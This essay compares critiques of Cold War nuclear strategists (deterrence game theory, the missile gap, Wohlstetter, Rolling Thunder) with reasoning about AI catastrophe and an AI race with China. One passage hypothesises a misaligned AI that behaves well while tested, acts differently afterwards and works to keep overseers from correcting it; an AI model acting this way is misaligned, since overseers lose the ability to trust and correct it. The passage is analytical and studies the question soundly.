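# Human opponents and technical failure in catastrophic risk reasoning: which criticisms of nuclear strategists apply to AI

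## What the nuclear strategists assumed and what their critics attacked

Nuclear strategy is the study of how states can make threats with nuclear weapons, defend against them and avoid having to fire them. In the United States, civilians did much of this work from the late 1940s onward, many of them at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that began as an Air Force project. These nuclear strategists, or defense intellectuals, reasoned mostly about an enemy, asking what Soviet leaders wanted, how they would interpret an American move and what they would do next. For decades, critics argued that the strategists' picture of this enemy was implausible.

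The dispute matters again because researchers who worry about catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on nuclear precedents. Part of their worry resembles the nuclear case, since companies and governments compete to build the most capable systems. They also worry about engineering accidents and about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended. It is far from clear that an objection to how strategists pictured the Kremlin applies to these last two worries at all.

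In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain. They range from studies of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, to proposals for an AI counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency and comparisons with the licensing of American reactors. Hatz left out works that invoke the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or recommending anything, and these looser uses are presumably more numerous. Critics usually object that the technologies differ, because AI has uses across the whole economy, software is hard to detect, and private firms lead the field. Hatz answers that the comparison can still supply concepts and warnings, and can make ambitious proposals respectable. The source of the danger also differs, and this affects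 which of the old criticisms of nuclear strategists are worth applying to AI.

### Strategists without a war to study

The speakers' biographies for the Institute for Strategic Studies' *Tenth Annual Conference* (1968) show that some strategists had both studied policy and worked in government or advised it. Thomas Schelling, who taught economics at Harvard and had served on RAND's staff, had advised the Departments of Defense and State. Henry Rowen had moved from a senior Pentagon post to the presidency of RAND. Herman Kahn had worked as a mathematician before joining RAND in 1948 as a senior physicist, and Bernard Brodie was a political scientist who had also worked there.

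The nuclear strategists had almost no experience of nuclear war to draw on. The United States had dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, on a country that had no nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war. By contrast, analysts in the Second World War could study real missions. Wohlstetter (1968), in *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, recalled that researchers with the Eighth Air Force compared missions in late 1942 and found that bombers without escort suffered seven times the losses of fully escorted ones. Nobody could run such a comparison for an exchange of hydrogen bombs. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, complained that the scientific literature on deterrence fell far short of the literature on inflation, Asiatic flu or smog.

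Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned RAND analyst, thought the lack of precedent for nuclear war was less of a handicap than it looked. He argued that a planner could fairly easily predict what 50 or 100 missiles of known accuracy and yield would do to ten or so unprotected air bases, because the result depends on a few measurable quantities. Wars between large armies are much harder to forecast, despite the many historical examples, because terrain, morale and training vary from place to place. His argument is persuasive about physical damage, but it does not extend to whether a government would order the attack, which was the question deterrence depended on.

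### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain from it. In his account of what strategists had learned about deterrence by 1960, Schelling mostly lists the conditions it depends on. The enemy must believe the threat, and belief depends partly on how much carrying it out would harm the party that makes it. The enemy must also have some tolerable alternative to the forbidden act. The threat also implies a promise to spare the enemy if he complies, since he has no reason to comply if destruction will follow whatever he does.

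A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, which strategists expected to target the other side's bombers and missiles. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Schelling argued that a balance in which either side can destroy the other is stable only if both can do so no matter who strikes first. Two gunfighters who can each kill the other have every reason to draw early, but they would gain nothing by it if both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim. The distinction changed how analysts counted weapons, since 200 bombers safe against attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

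On this view, protecting missiles made war less likely, and weapons that could hit only cities were "profoundly defensive" because they gave their owner no reason to strike first. Schelling also thought it important for a government with no plan for surprise attack to let its enemy see that it had none.

All of this assumes an opponent that forms expectations about what we will do and adjusts its behavior to them. Schelling took the word "strategy" from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose.

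### A standoff as a table of payoffs

The four-cell table below, from Zagare's *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018), shows such a standoff in its simplest form. Two nuclear states each choose whether to wait or to attack. The first number in each cell is State A's ranking of that outcome and the second is State B's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | State B waits | State B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
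| State A attacks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A does better by attacking (4 instead of 3). If B attacks, A still does better by attacking (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both attack and get 2, although both would have got 3 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Many strategists preferred another game, chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides and being beaten is the second worst. In chicken, the side that commits first has the advantage because it leaves the other to back down.

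Neither table allows retaliation, since both sides choose once and the game ends. Zagare therefore adds a move in which a state that waited and was attacked can strike back. With the same rankings as in the table, there is now a new solution in which both sides wait and intend to retaliate if attacked, and neither gains by departing from it. Mutual attack is still a solution too, so rational players can keep the peace in this model but will not necessarily do so.

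Schelling had instead asked how much mistrust a peaceful standoff can withstand. He supposed that peace is worth 1 to each side, mutual attack 0, striking alone 0.5 and being struck alone −0.5. With these payoffs, neither side has a reason to attack. He then gave each side a fixed probability, *p*, of attacking even when it should not, which could represent irrationality, a misjudgement of what the other side wants, or a launch by mistake. If the other side intends to wait, choosing to wait is now worth (1 − *p*)² and choosing to attack is worth (1 − *p*)/2.

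| Chance *p* that each side attacks regardless | Value of choosing to wait | Value of choosing to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With these payoffs, neither side attacks deliberately until *p* reaches one half, and then both do. Schelling had expected small fears to feed on each other gradually, but found that in this model they do not.

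It is unclear how much RAND's advice relied on such tables. Wohlstetter wrote that studies like his had made little or no use of game theory. They relied on models of bases, fuel, warheads and costs. Critics who attacked the mathematics of games may therefore have missed much of the practical work, though that work also assumed an enemy who would look for the weak point and use it.

### Four objections

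The calculating-opponent objection is that strategists assumed the enemy would weigh gains and losses consistently and rationally, which real governments do not do. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist and game theorist, made this objection in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). According to a 1970 review in The New York Review of Books, he accused the strategists of treating the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, and of assuming players who are fully rational and indifferent to what happens to their rivals. The zero-sum charge does not fit Schelling, who called pure conflict a special case that would arise only in a war of extermination. Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, conceded that the charge does not fit the field as a whole, though he attacked the field on nearly everything else.

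Philip Green, a political scientist who expanded his attack in the book *Deadly Logic* (1966), focused on rationality. He argued that deterrence requires most decision-makers in all the major nuclear powers to act rationally most of the time, and only for the specific ends of a deterrence policy. He called this a heroic assumption, given the pressures of the Cold War on how governments gather and pass on information. Zagare, who defends game theory, finds a related fault in Schelling's reasoning. If the game is chicken, retaliating after an attack only makes matters worse for the victim, so the threat works only if the enemy expects an irrational response. Schelling must then assume that leaders are rational when others deter them but irrational when they deter others, and a theorist free to switch between these assumptions can explain anything.

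Schelling said he adopted the assumption because it was productive for theory, and he warned that the results might prove either a good approximation of reality or a caricature. He also noted that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. This seems an adequate defence of the theory, but it is a weaker defence of advice to governments. Green complained that Schelling first offered certain arrangements as possibilities and then, in his later writing, treated them as the best policies.

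A second criticism, the misread-signal objection, is that governments often misread each other's threats and reassurances. A signal is an action or statement meant to change what another party believes about one's intentions or resolve. Schelling regarded most conflicts as bargaining, some of it wordless, as when an army occupies or evacuates territory. In support, he reported experiments such as one in which two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles and kept their shares only if the divisions matched, which they often did. Green replied that the stakes were tiny or imaginary, and that the participants' backgrounds were so similar that they already thought alike. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had induced something closer to real hostility in similar experiments and had reached tentative conclusions opposite to Schelling's. Robert Jervis later argued more generally,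 in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), that leaders fit new evidence to what they already believe and think their own intentions are clearer to others than they are. The American bombing of North Vietnam, meant partly to signal resolve, became a much-discussed example.

The self-made-enemy objection is that preparing for a hostile rival exaggerates the hostility and then helps to produce it. In an example from Schelling, an armed householder meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling looked for arrangements that would calm both parties, while the critics asked whether the strategists had armed the householder for no good reason. They could cite American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein's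 study of the crises of 1962 and 1973, argued that threats and deployments intended to restrain Soviet leaders had helped to provoke them. This objection depends more than the others on how the opponent behaves, because the opponent has to notice our preparations, draw conclusions about our intentions and arm itself in response.

The neglected-accident objection is that strategists studied decisions to attack and gave too little attention to failures of machines and organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies have so many hidden interactions and so little slack that serious accidents will happen however careful the operators are. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which documents false alarms and other close calls.

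The charge of neglect is somewhat unfair to Schelling. He listed faulty information, panic, misuse of authority and mechanical failure among the possible causes of a major war, and observed that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room. He also treated incomplete control as a tactic, defining brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control, so that the enemy gives way to escape the shared danger. In one version of his surprise-attack game, each side sets the sensitivity of its warning system. A more sensitive system misses fewer real attacks but produces more false alarms, and each side, choosing alone, sets the sensitivity higher than is best for the two together. If both sides were equally unlikely to attack on purpose and had to accept identical systems, their best bargain would be to have no warning systems.

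In these models, Schelling treats the chance of a mistaken launch as a given number or as a property of the warning equipment, and then analyses how two governments respond to it. He does not examine how an organisation makes mistakes, which is the question Perrow and Sagan started with.

The most considered reply to the critics came from Hedley Bull, who did not share the strategists' confidence in reason. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics*, Bull (1968) noted that people had questioned the strategists' methods, their usefulness to society and their integrity of purpose. He thought some of the criticism too scurrilous to deserve a reply, but granted that some raised important issues. Bull had directed the British Foreign Office's research unit on arms control and disarmament, and he regarded folly and miscalculation by states as normal. It was evidently possible to defend strategic studies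 as a field without assuming that opponents calculate rationally.

### Two objections that need no opponent

Critics also charged the strategists with false precision. Green found that Kahn's work on civil defence put the toll of a "likely" nuclear attack at anywhere from 2 million to 90 million dead, with no visible principle behind the choice of figures. Kahn admitted that the study behind his estimates did not cover how the effects of an attack would interact. The reviewer of another Schelling book in The New York Review of Books, who otherwise admired the civilian strategists, wrote that many of their recommendations rested on "slide-rule speculation".

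Forecasts of nuclear war had no track record. In *Strange Stability*, an essay on the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, Matias (2026) takes up the naval officer Michael Axel's point that when states rarely use a weapon, policymakers feel pressed to rely on experts' speculative forecasts. Matias sees the same pattern in warnings about future AI. Wohlstetter could claim a modest record on narrower matters. By his own account, two studies from the early 1950s had correctly estimated how long particular ways of protecting bombers and missiles would remain adequate. But success in predicting technology lends little support to casualty estimates.

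The other charge concerns language. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, presented at a conference in 1987, Carol Cohn argued that the strategists' specialised vocabulary, which she called "technostrategic", reflected and shaped American nuclear planning and allowed its speakers to think and act as they did. Larkin (2025) summarises the effect in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*: euphemism let the strategists put off facing the weapons' deadly consequences, chauvinist language kept up an appearance of masculine control, and the victims dropped out of the conversation.

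Both charges may well be justified, and both apply to some writing about AI. They fall outside this comparison because they do not depend on who or what causes the harm, so they cannot help separate dangers that involve an enemy from those that do not. An invented number or a euphemism for mass death is as misleading in a study of reactor failures as in a study of Soviet intentions.

### An opponent, an accident, a misaligned system

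Wohlstetter used public utilities to illustrate the basic difference between natural obstacles and human opponents. The engineers of a telephone network or a Japanese express railway have to overcome difficult terrain, storms and earthquakes, and sabotage is a minor concern. A planner of arms or arms control has to expect obstacles that other people create, and success depends on the decisions of governments that are at least partly hostile. Unlike a storm, an air force that finds one route well defended will look for another.

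An accident here means harm that nobody intended, caused by faulty parts, faulty procedures or the interaction between them. Accidents can have obscure causes and do enormous damage, but threats and reassurance can't prevent them. The remedies are inspection, spare capacity and better design, and a repair that works will usually keep working until conditions change. Even a sound measure against an opponent works only for a limited time, because the opponent is studying how to get round it.

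A misaligned system is an AI system whose behaviour serves goals its developers did not intend, and it does not fall clearly on either side of that line. It originates like an accident, through faulty training or specification, but it may behave like an opponent. A simple system that pursues the wrong target whether or not anyone is watching is a malfunctioning machine. A more capable one might form expectations about its overseers, behave well while they test it and differently afterwards, or act to keep them from correcting it. The boundary between these kinds of system is probably not sharp, and a developer may not know which it has built. Even a system that responds like an opponent need not resemble a government. It may want nothing that a threat could take away, and it may not share the background that allowed Schelling's volunteers to agree on how to divide $100.

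Which criticisms apply to a case depends on whether there is an opponent, which may be a machine, that interprets our conduct and changes its own in response. The opponent must understand our conduct in some way, not just be affected by it. Bacteria become resistant to a drug because doctors prescribe it, but they expect nothing of doctors, so warning them would be pointless. If there is such an opponent, it makes sense to ask whether we have overrated its reasoning, whether it will understand our signals, and whether our precautions are making it more dangerous. Without one, those three objections don't apply, and the objection about neglected accidents becomes more important.

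A faulty AI system may not react to what its developer does, while a rival company watches that developer closely and cuts its own testing short to keep up. Such race dynamics, in which each developer or state feels pressure to move faster and take more risk because it expects a rival to do so, add human opponents to a danger that began as an engineering problem. The literature Hatz reviewed reflects the older division between human opponents and technical failure fairly well. Works on international strategy deal with rival powers, and works on domestic regulation borrow from nuclear plant safety. Those are two of the four headings under which Hatz sorts the 43 works, and the others are the early history of the technology and international institutions. None of the four is specifically for AI systems that may themselves be opponents.

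## The missile gap and the calculating attacker

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. An ICBM can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour, and in those years nobody could shoot one down. Politicians and journalists called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap, but it never existed. The analysts' early 1960 forecast of Soviet ICBMs for the middle of 1961 was about ten times the actual number. Reasoning about a calculating opponent should have worked well in this case, because the Soviet government was real, hostile, secretive and armed.

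### Counting missiles that nobody had seen

The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. The CIA, the State Department and the armed services jointly wrote the official American forecasts, called National Intelligence Estimates, and any of them could dissent. In December 1957 the estimators judged that the Soviet programme had extremely high priority and was perhaps already a crash effort. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) records that they defined a "substantial" capability as 500 missiles with trained units at finished sites, and admitted that the number was arbitrary. They thought the Soviet Union could reach this capability between mid-1960 and mid-1962, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. Later forecasts were progressively lower.

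| Forecast made in | By | For | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | mid-1963 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force intelligence | mid-1963 | 640 |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | mid-1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 |

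Almost none of these figures before the last were based on missiles that anyone had seen. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960, an exhaustive review had not positively identified any operational launch site away from the test range. The analysts still believed that the Soviets were producing missiles in series, because enough time had passed since the first tests, most tests had succeeded, and firings had become more frequent. By June 1961 they had examined about 100 suspected areas, dismissed most of them and confirmed none.

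The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) used calculations to fill gaps in the evidence. It estimated that a single large factory could make 10 to 15 ICBMs a month and would have supplied 125 to 200 for military use by mid-1961. It also estimated how many launchers a Soviet planner would need for one salvo. About 50 would give high confidence of hitting each of the 25 main American metropolitan areas. About 100 would give a moderate chance of severely damaging the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, and 200 would add the less protected missile sites. To get these numbers, the estimators had to decide which targets the Soviets thought worth attacking, how much damage they would want and how sure of achieving it they would need to be. They said they used American standards for all of this.

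They wrote that such calculations gave no firm basis for judging Soviet goals, but still concluded that Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical. They had some other evidence, including a private remark by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that 300 missiles were enough to destroy the United States. The absence of visible sites did little to correct the forecast, because Soviet secrecy would explain it as well as a small programme would.

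Much of the disagreement between agencies also came from their assumptions about Soviet aims. In the February 1960 estimate, the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the majority saw no sign of a crash programme and expected Soviet leaders to want a force that could deter or pre-empt an American attack. The head of Air Force intelligence thought they would accept nothing less than "decisive military superiority", so he gave higher numbers. By the end of that year, the Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 and the Air Force expected 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

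The State Department's director of intelligence had a different complaint about the estimate of June 1961. He argued that policymakers needed to know both the most likely force and the largest one the evidence could not rule out, which he put at 200 launchers. This is a fair request when underestimating the force could mean losing the bombers on the ground. But planners may then buy weapons as if they expected the largest possible force, in which case the analysts' distinction between what an opponent could do and what it would do hardly matters.

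Photographs settled the question. The CIA's U-2 aircraft had covered only part of the Soviet Union, but its Corona satellites, which returned their first film in August 1960, covered much more. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The low figure assumed a few launchers at the test range and one working complex, perhaps at Plesetsk in the north-west. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later put the number at exactly four, against about forty American ICBMs. The agencies now thought that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their bulky first-generation missiles while they developed a better one. They also estimated, more confidently than before, that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 working launchers for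 shorter-range missiles. Most of these were within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so Soviet rockets were a serious threat mainly to America's allies.

In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, former CIA analysts Bird and Bird blame the error on Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence collection, biased analysis and deceptive Soviet announcements, as well as the real success of Soviet tests. Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The June 1961 estimate included a clandestine report that talk of "hundreds" was a pretence to impress the West. This case fits the misread-signal objection poorly, because many Americans understood the boast as Khrushchev meant it, and the United States built a larger missile force against the Soviet Union as a result.

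### Wohlstetter's argument

RAND's most influential contribution to the debate was Wohlstetter's (1958) *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959. He attacked the belief, which he found among almost all writers on the subject, that general war became practically impossible once both sides had nuclear weapons.

Wohlstetter thought it was a mistake to answer Soviet rockets by matching them, since only a force that can strike back after an attack deters. He then asked how an intelligent attacker would try to destroy the American force. Western writers tended to imagine a convenient enemy who sent his bombers over the Arctic and through the American radar line, giving plenty of warning. Wohlstetter called such attack plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies".

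The journalist Richard Rovere had written that, even with ten thousand missiles, only an insane adventurer would attack a country that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten bombers stood in ten separate, very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million. Costs also favoured the attacker. A squadron of heavy bombers with its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it might cost $16 million. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better. The flying hours on public record implied that about 4 per cent of the bombers were in the air at any time, not the third that many people believed.

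Besides surviving an attack, a retaliatory force had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents, receive the order to retaliate, reach the Soviet Union with enough fuel, get past its defences, and destroy targets that might be sheltered. Failure at any of these six tasks would prevent effective retaliation, and the attacker could study them all and choose when to strike. Wohlstetter was particularly doubtful about the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States planned to station in Europe. They would be too exposed to survive an attack but well placed to start one, so they might provoke the Soviet Union without deterring it.

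He turned to motive only after that. He argued that Soviet leaders would compare the risks of attacking with the risks of waiting, and that waiting might sometimes look worse, for example if they faced defeat in a smaller war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an expected American attack. He did not claim that they wanted a war. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If its leaders were confident of keeping their losses well below that, he wrote, striking first would be "the sensible choice for them".

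### The attacker in the argument

Green included Wohlstetter among the strategists whose pronouncements he found oracular. He criticized the assumption that a statesman and the analyst who studies him see and judge the situation in much the same way. The missile estimates support his criticism, since they rested on the assumption that Soviet planners shared American standards. Green also doubted that governments make the free decisions the argument depends on, because earlier events may have closed off most of the options. Officials who take each step for some military gain can be rational every time and still end up in a nuclear war. Calculating a Soviet choice also required putting numbers on what Soviet leaders valued, which no strategist could do. Green named Rapoport among the writers who had already pointed out the defects of game theory for this purpose.

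Rapoport complained that the strategists' players care nothing about what happens to their rivals. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, thought this description fit the American and Soviet governments and concluded that the United States should attack at once. Field (2014) argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that players who were both rational and wholly self-regarding would have fought, so the long peace is evidence against the theory. He probably overstates the case, because attacking first is clearly best only if it has a good chance of disarming the victim, and the protected forces that Wohlstetter wanted were meant to remove that chance.

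Ellsberg instead found it hard to keep believing in a Soviet plan to conquer the world. He thought the years from 1959 to 1962 were the only time when the Soviet Union might have built enough missiles to disarm the United States, and Khrushchev had knowingly let them pass. Khrushchev still seems to have been calculating. He saved money on a clumsy missile, waited for a better one and bluffed in the meantime, although the bluff went badly. The analysts misjudged his aims more than his ability to reason. The calculating-opponent objection, at least in the form that says governments do not weigh costs, therefore explains less of the missile gap than one might expect.

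Wohlstetter's defenders also reply that his argument never relied on a missile count. His article contains no forecast of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have. Bombers in the open are vulnerable whichever side has more missiles, and his main remedy was to protect them. He also didn't need to assume that a Soviet leader was bent on war, only that one might someday, in a bad crisis, think waiting was riskier than attacking. An engineer reasons similarly when she designs a bridge to withstand a flood that may never come.

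This seems right as a principle for designing forces, but it does much less to justify the urgency of 1959. The estimators calculated that the Soviet Union needed about 100 launchers for even a moderate chance of crippling the bomber bases. After lowering their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, they judged that Soviet ICBMs posed only a limited threat to nuclear forces based in the United States. Soviet bombers and submarines remained a threat, but the missile attack that most alarmed people required a force that did not yet exist. Some readers also took from Wohlstetter what they already wanted. In February 1959, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* agreed that what counted was what would survive an attack, and concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal".

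### Did the build-up create the threat?

Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. It kept building after the missile gap disappeared. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that American forces were superior, and over the following years the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. From the middle of the decade the Soviet Union built ICBMs very quickly, and by October 1972 American intelligence estimated that it had about 1,527 ICBM launchers, against 1,054 American ones.

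According to the self-made-enemy objection, Americans armed against an imaginary Soviet lead and so provoked the Soviet Union into making it real. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had presided over much of the build-up, said something similar in 1967. He explained that the United States had bought more than it needed because it could not be sure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviet Union had then reacted. Intelligence analysts had partly foreseen this effect. In February 1960 they expected the planned American silos to raise Soviet requirements steeply. By June 1961 they calculated that an attacker would need several thousand launchers to destroy those silos, but they could not tell whether Moscow would respond by building many more missiles or hardly any.

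Historians and strategists still disagree about how much of the Soviet build-up this explains. In the 1970s Wohlstetter pointed out that American forecasts for most of the previous decade had been too low, and that American spending on strategic forces had fallen. Neither fact fits a simple spiral. The political scientist Graham Allison looked for causes within each government, such as the ambitions of military services and the momentum of weapons programmes. Other accounts stress the Soviet humiliation over Cuba and the support Khrushchev's successors gave the military.

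The September 1961 estimate still held that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs and were only waiting for a better missile. If that was right, a Soviet build-up was coming anyway, and American policy may have affected its size and speed more than whether it happened. But the same agencies had just been wrong about Soviet aims, so their view is weak evidence. It is reasonable to think that the imaginary gap hastened the American programme, and that the real American lead gave Moscow a strong reason to catch up. Nobody can say with confidence how many of the 1,527 launchers these effects account for.

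### Szilárd, Ellsberg and the builders of AGI

Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher, argued in 2022 that people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people) could make the same mistake. Despite his efforts at secrecy, Szilárd helped start the American bomb project because he feared a German one, but the German government decided against a wartime bomb programme in 1942. Ellsberg had written against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, but the supposed missile gap persuaded him to work seventy-hour weeks at RAND. He and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to use it.

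Belfield saw the same urgency and sense of special knowledge among people who worry about AGI. He feared that they would one day support an all-out American project because they believed a less careful rival was close behind. He advised making sure that the race is real, being wary when secrecy prevents anyone from checking, and remembering that governments cannot run such a project without the experts.

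His account simplifies the history a little. He dated the discovery that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to the June 1961 estimate, but that estimate still gave 50 to 100 launchers. He also chose races that turned out to be illusory, so his examples cannot show how often such fears are wrong. He acknowledged that officials also underestimate rivals, as when the Americans expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb and it took four years. Szilárd was not foolish to worry in 1939. The more disturbing part of the comparison is that the work continued after the reason for hurrying disappeared. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, but no other scientist left for that reason. The United States did not slow its missile programme after September 1961 either.

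### Is China racing?

Many American politicians and executives describe AI as a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several examples, including a congressional commission on relations with China that called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Nor do they see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations associated with the United States had constructed and promoted nearly all of the story of a race, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology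 companies with an interest in it. Washington has not always behaved as if it were racing, either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Evidence about China's capacity would not settle whether it wants to race. The remaining export controls may leave China short of hardware, but a government that badly wanted to race and could not get the chips might look much like one that did not care. The analysts of 1960 wrongly inferred what the Soviets would build from what they could build. Inferring that China does not want to build something because it cannot yet do so would be the same mistake in reverse.

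There are good reasons to take the rivalry seriously. Public statements prove little about a government that can keep secrets, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were beginning to talk about superintelligence. They also expect better algorithms to reduce the hardware needed, so a lead in chips may not last. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, even a modest chance that China will try is worth preparing for.

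Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known case for racing in 2024, also argued that racing could help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe and could negotiate rules for everyone else from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack before the United States won the race, that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the current administration has shown little concern for whether the resulting system would be properly aligned. The last reply is about one government and could go out of date. The first is harder to dismiss, although Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily go to war with a nuclear power over a computing project.

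A country can take a rival seriously without racing it. Wohlstetter distinguished between matching an enemy's weapons and protecting one's own. For AI, protection would include guarding models against theft and data centres against sabotage, which makes sense whether or not China is racing and gives Beijing less reason for alarm than a crash programme would. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. This is the original form of the self-made-enemy objection, in which both sides are human and listen to what the other says. It would apply even if AI systems were perfectly obedient.

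Assuming the worst about a rival state can give it a reason to arm. Testing an AI model as though it might be hostile usually doesn't make the model more dangerous, unless text about hostile AI can make models hostile, which experiments would have to settle. But precautions against a rival state can conflict with precautions against AI. Theorists have modelled how races affect safety, and the basic worry is that a government that hurries AI development to guard against China gives its developers less time to guard against their own systems.

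## The bombing of North Vietnam as a signal

From March 1965 until the end of October 1968, American aircraft bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. The communist government in Hanoi was directing and supplying the Viet Cong, the guerrillas who were close to defeating the American-backed government of South Vietnam. At first, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers chose targets mainly to convince Hanoi's leaders that the United States would stay in the war, that the bombing would get worse, and that it would end if they stopped supporting the Viet Cong.

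Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles backfired because Americans believed them. Hanoi's leaders seem to have understood much of what the bombing was meant to signal, though critics of the strategists often cite it as a signal that Hanoi misread. The leaders endured more than three years of bombing without doing what Washington wanted.

### Harm as a means of bargaining

Schelling (1966) set out a general theory of this kind of bombing in *Arms and Influence*. A strong enough army can seize a town whatever its inhabitants want. It can also hurt people until they choose to do something that makes the pain stop. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the book's opening chapter, treats this second use of force as bargaining. The attacker has to know what the victim values and fears, and the victim has to know which behaviour will end the pain. Damage already done matters only because of what it leads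 the victim to expect, so a government that destroys everything at once has nothing left to threaten. American officials reasoned the same way at a conference in Honolulu in April 1965. They agreed not to "kill the hostage" by destroying valuable targets around Hanoi, according to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, a section of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

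Making an enemy act is usually harder than deterring him. Schelling called the harder task compellence in *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter. A government that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait, and the mines' position shows the enemy where not to go. To compel, it has to start doing harm and promise to stop when the enemy complies. The enemy then needs to know what to do, how much and by when, and he needs some assurance that another demand will not follow. He also has to give way in public, so he loses prestige as well as whatever he concedes.

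Schelling sorted compellent actions by who is able to stop the harm.

| Who can stop the harm | Consequence for the bargaining |
|---|---|
| Only the target, by complying | Ideal for the coercer, because everything depends on the target's choice |
| Either side | Less risky for the coercer, but the target may hold out and hope the coercer gives up |
| The coercer, once the target has complied | The target has to worry about further demands |
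| Only the coercer, at any time | The harm has no fixed connection with what the target does |

McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, wanted a bombing campaign that either side could stop. After the Viet Cong attacked American installations at Pleiku in February 1965, Bundy (1965), in *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, proposed "sustained reprisal", in which bombing would rise and fall with the level of Viet Cong violence. He suggested that Washington might publish weekly lists of Viet Cong outrages to make the connection plain. He guessed that the policy had a 25 to 75 per cent chance of success. He thought it worthwhile even if it failed, partly because nobody could then say that the United States had not done all it could.

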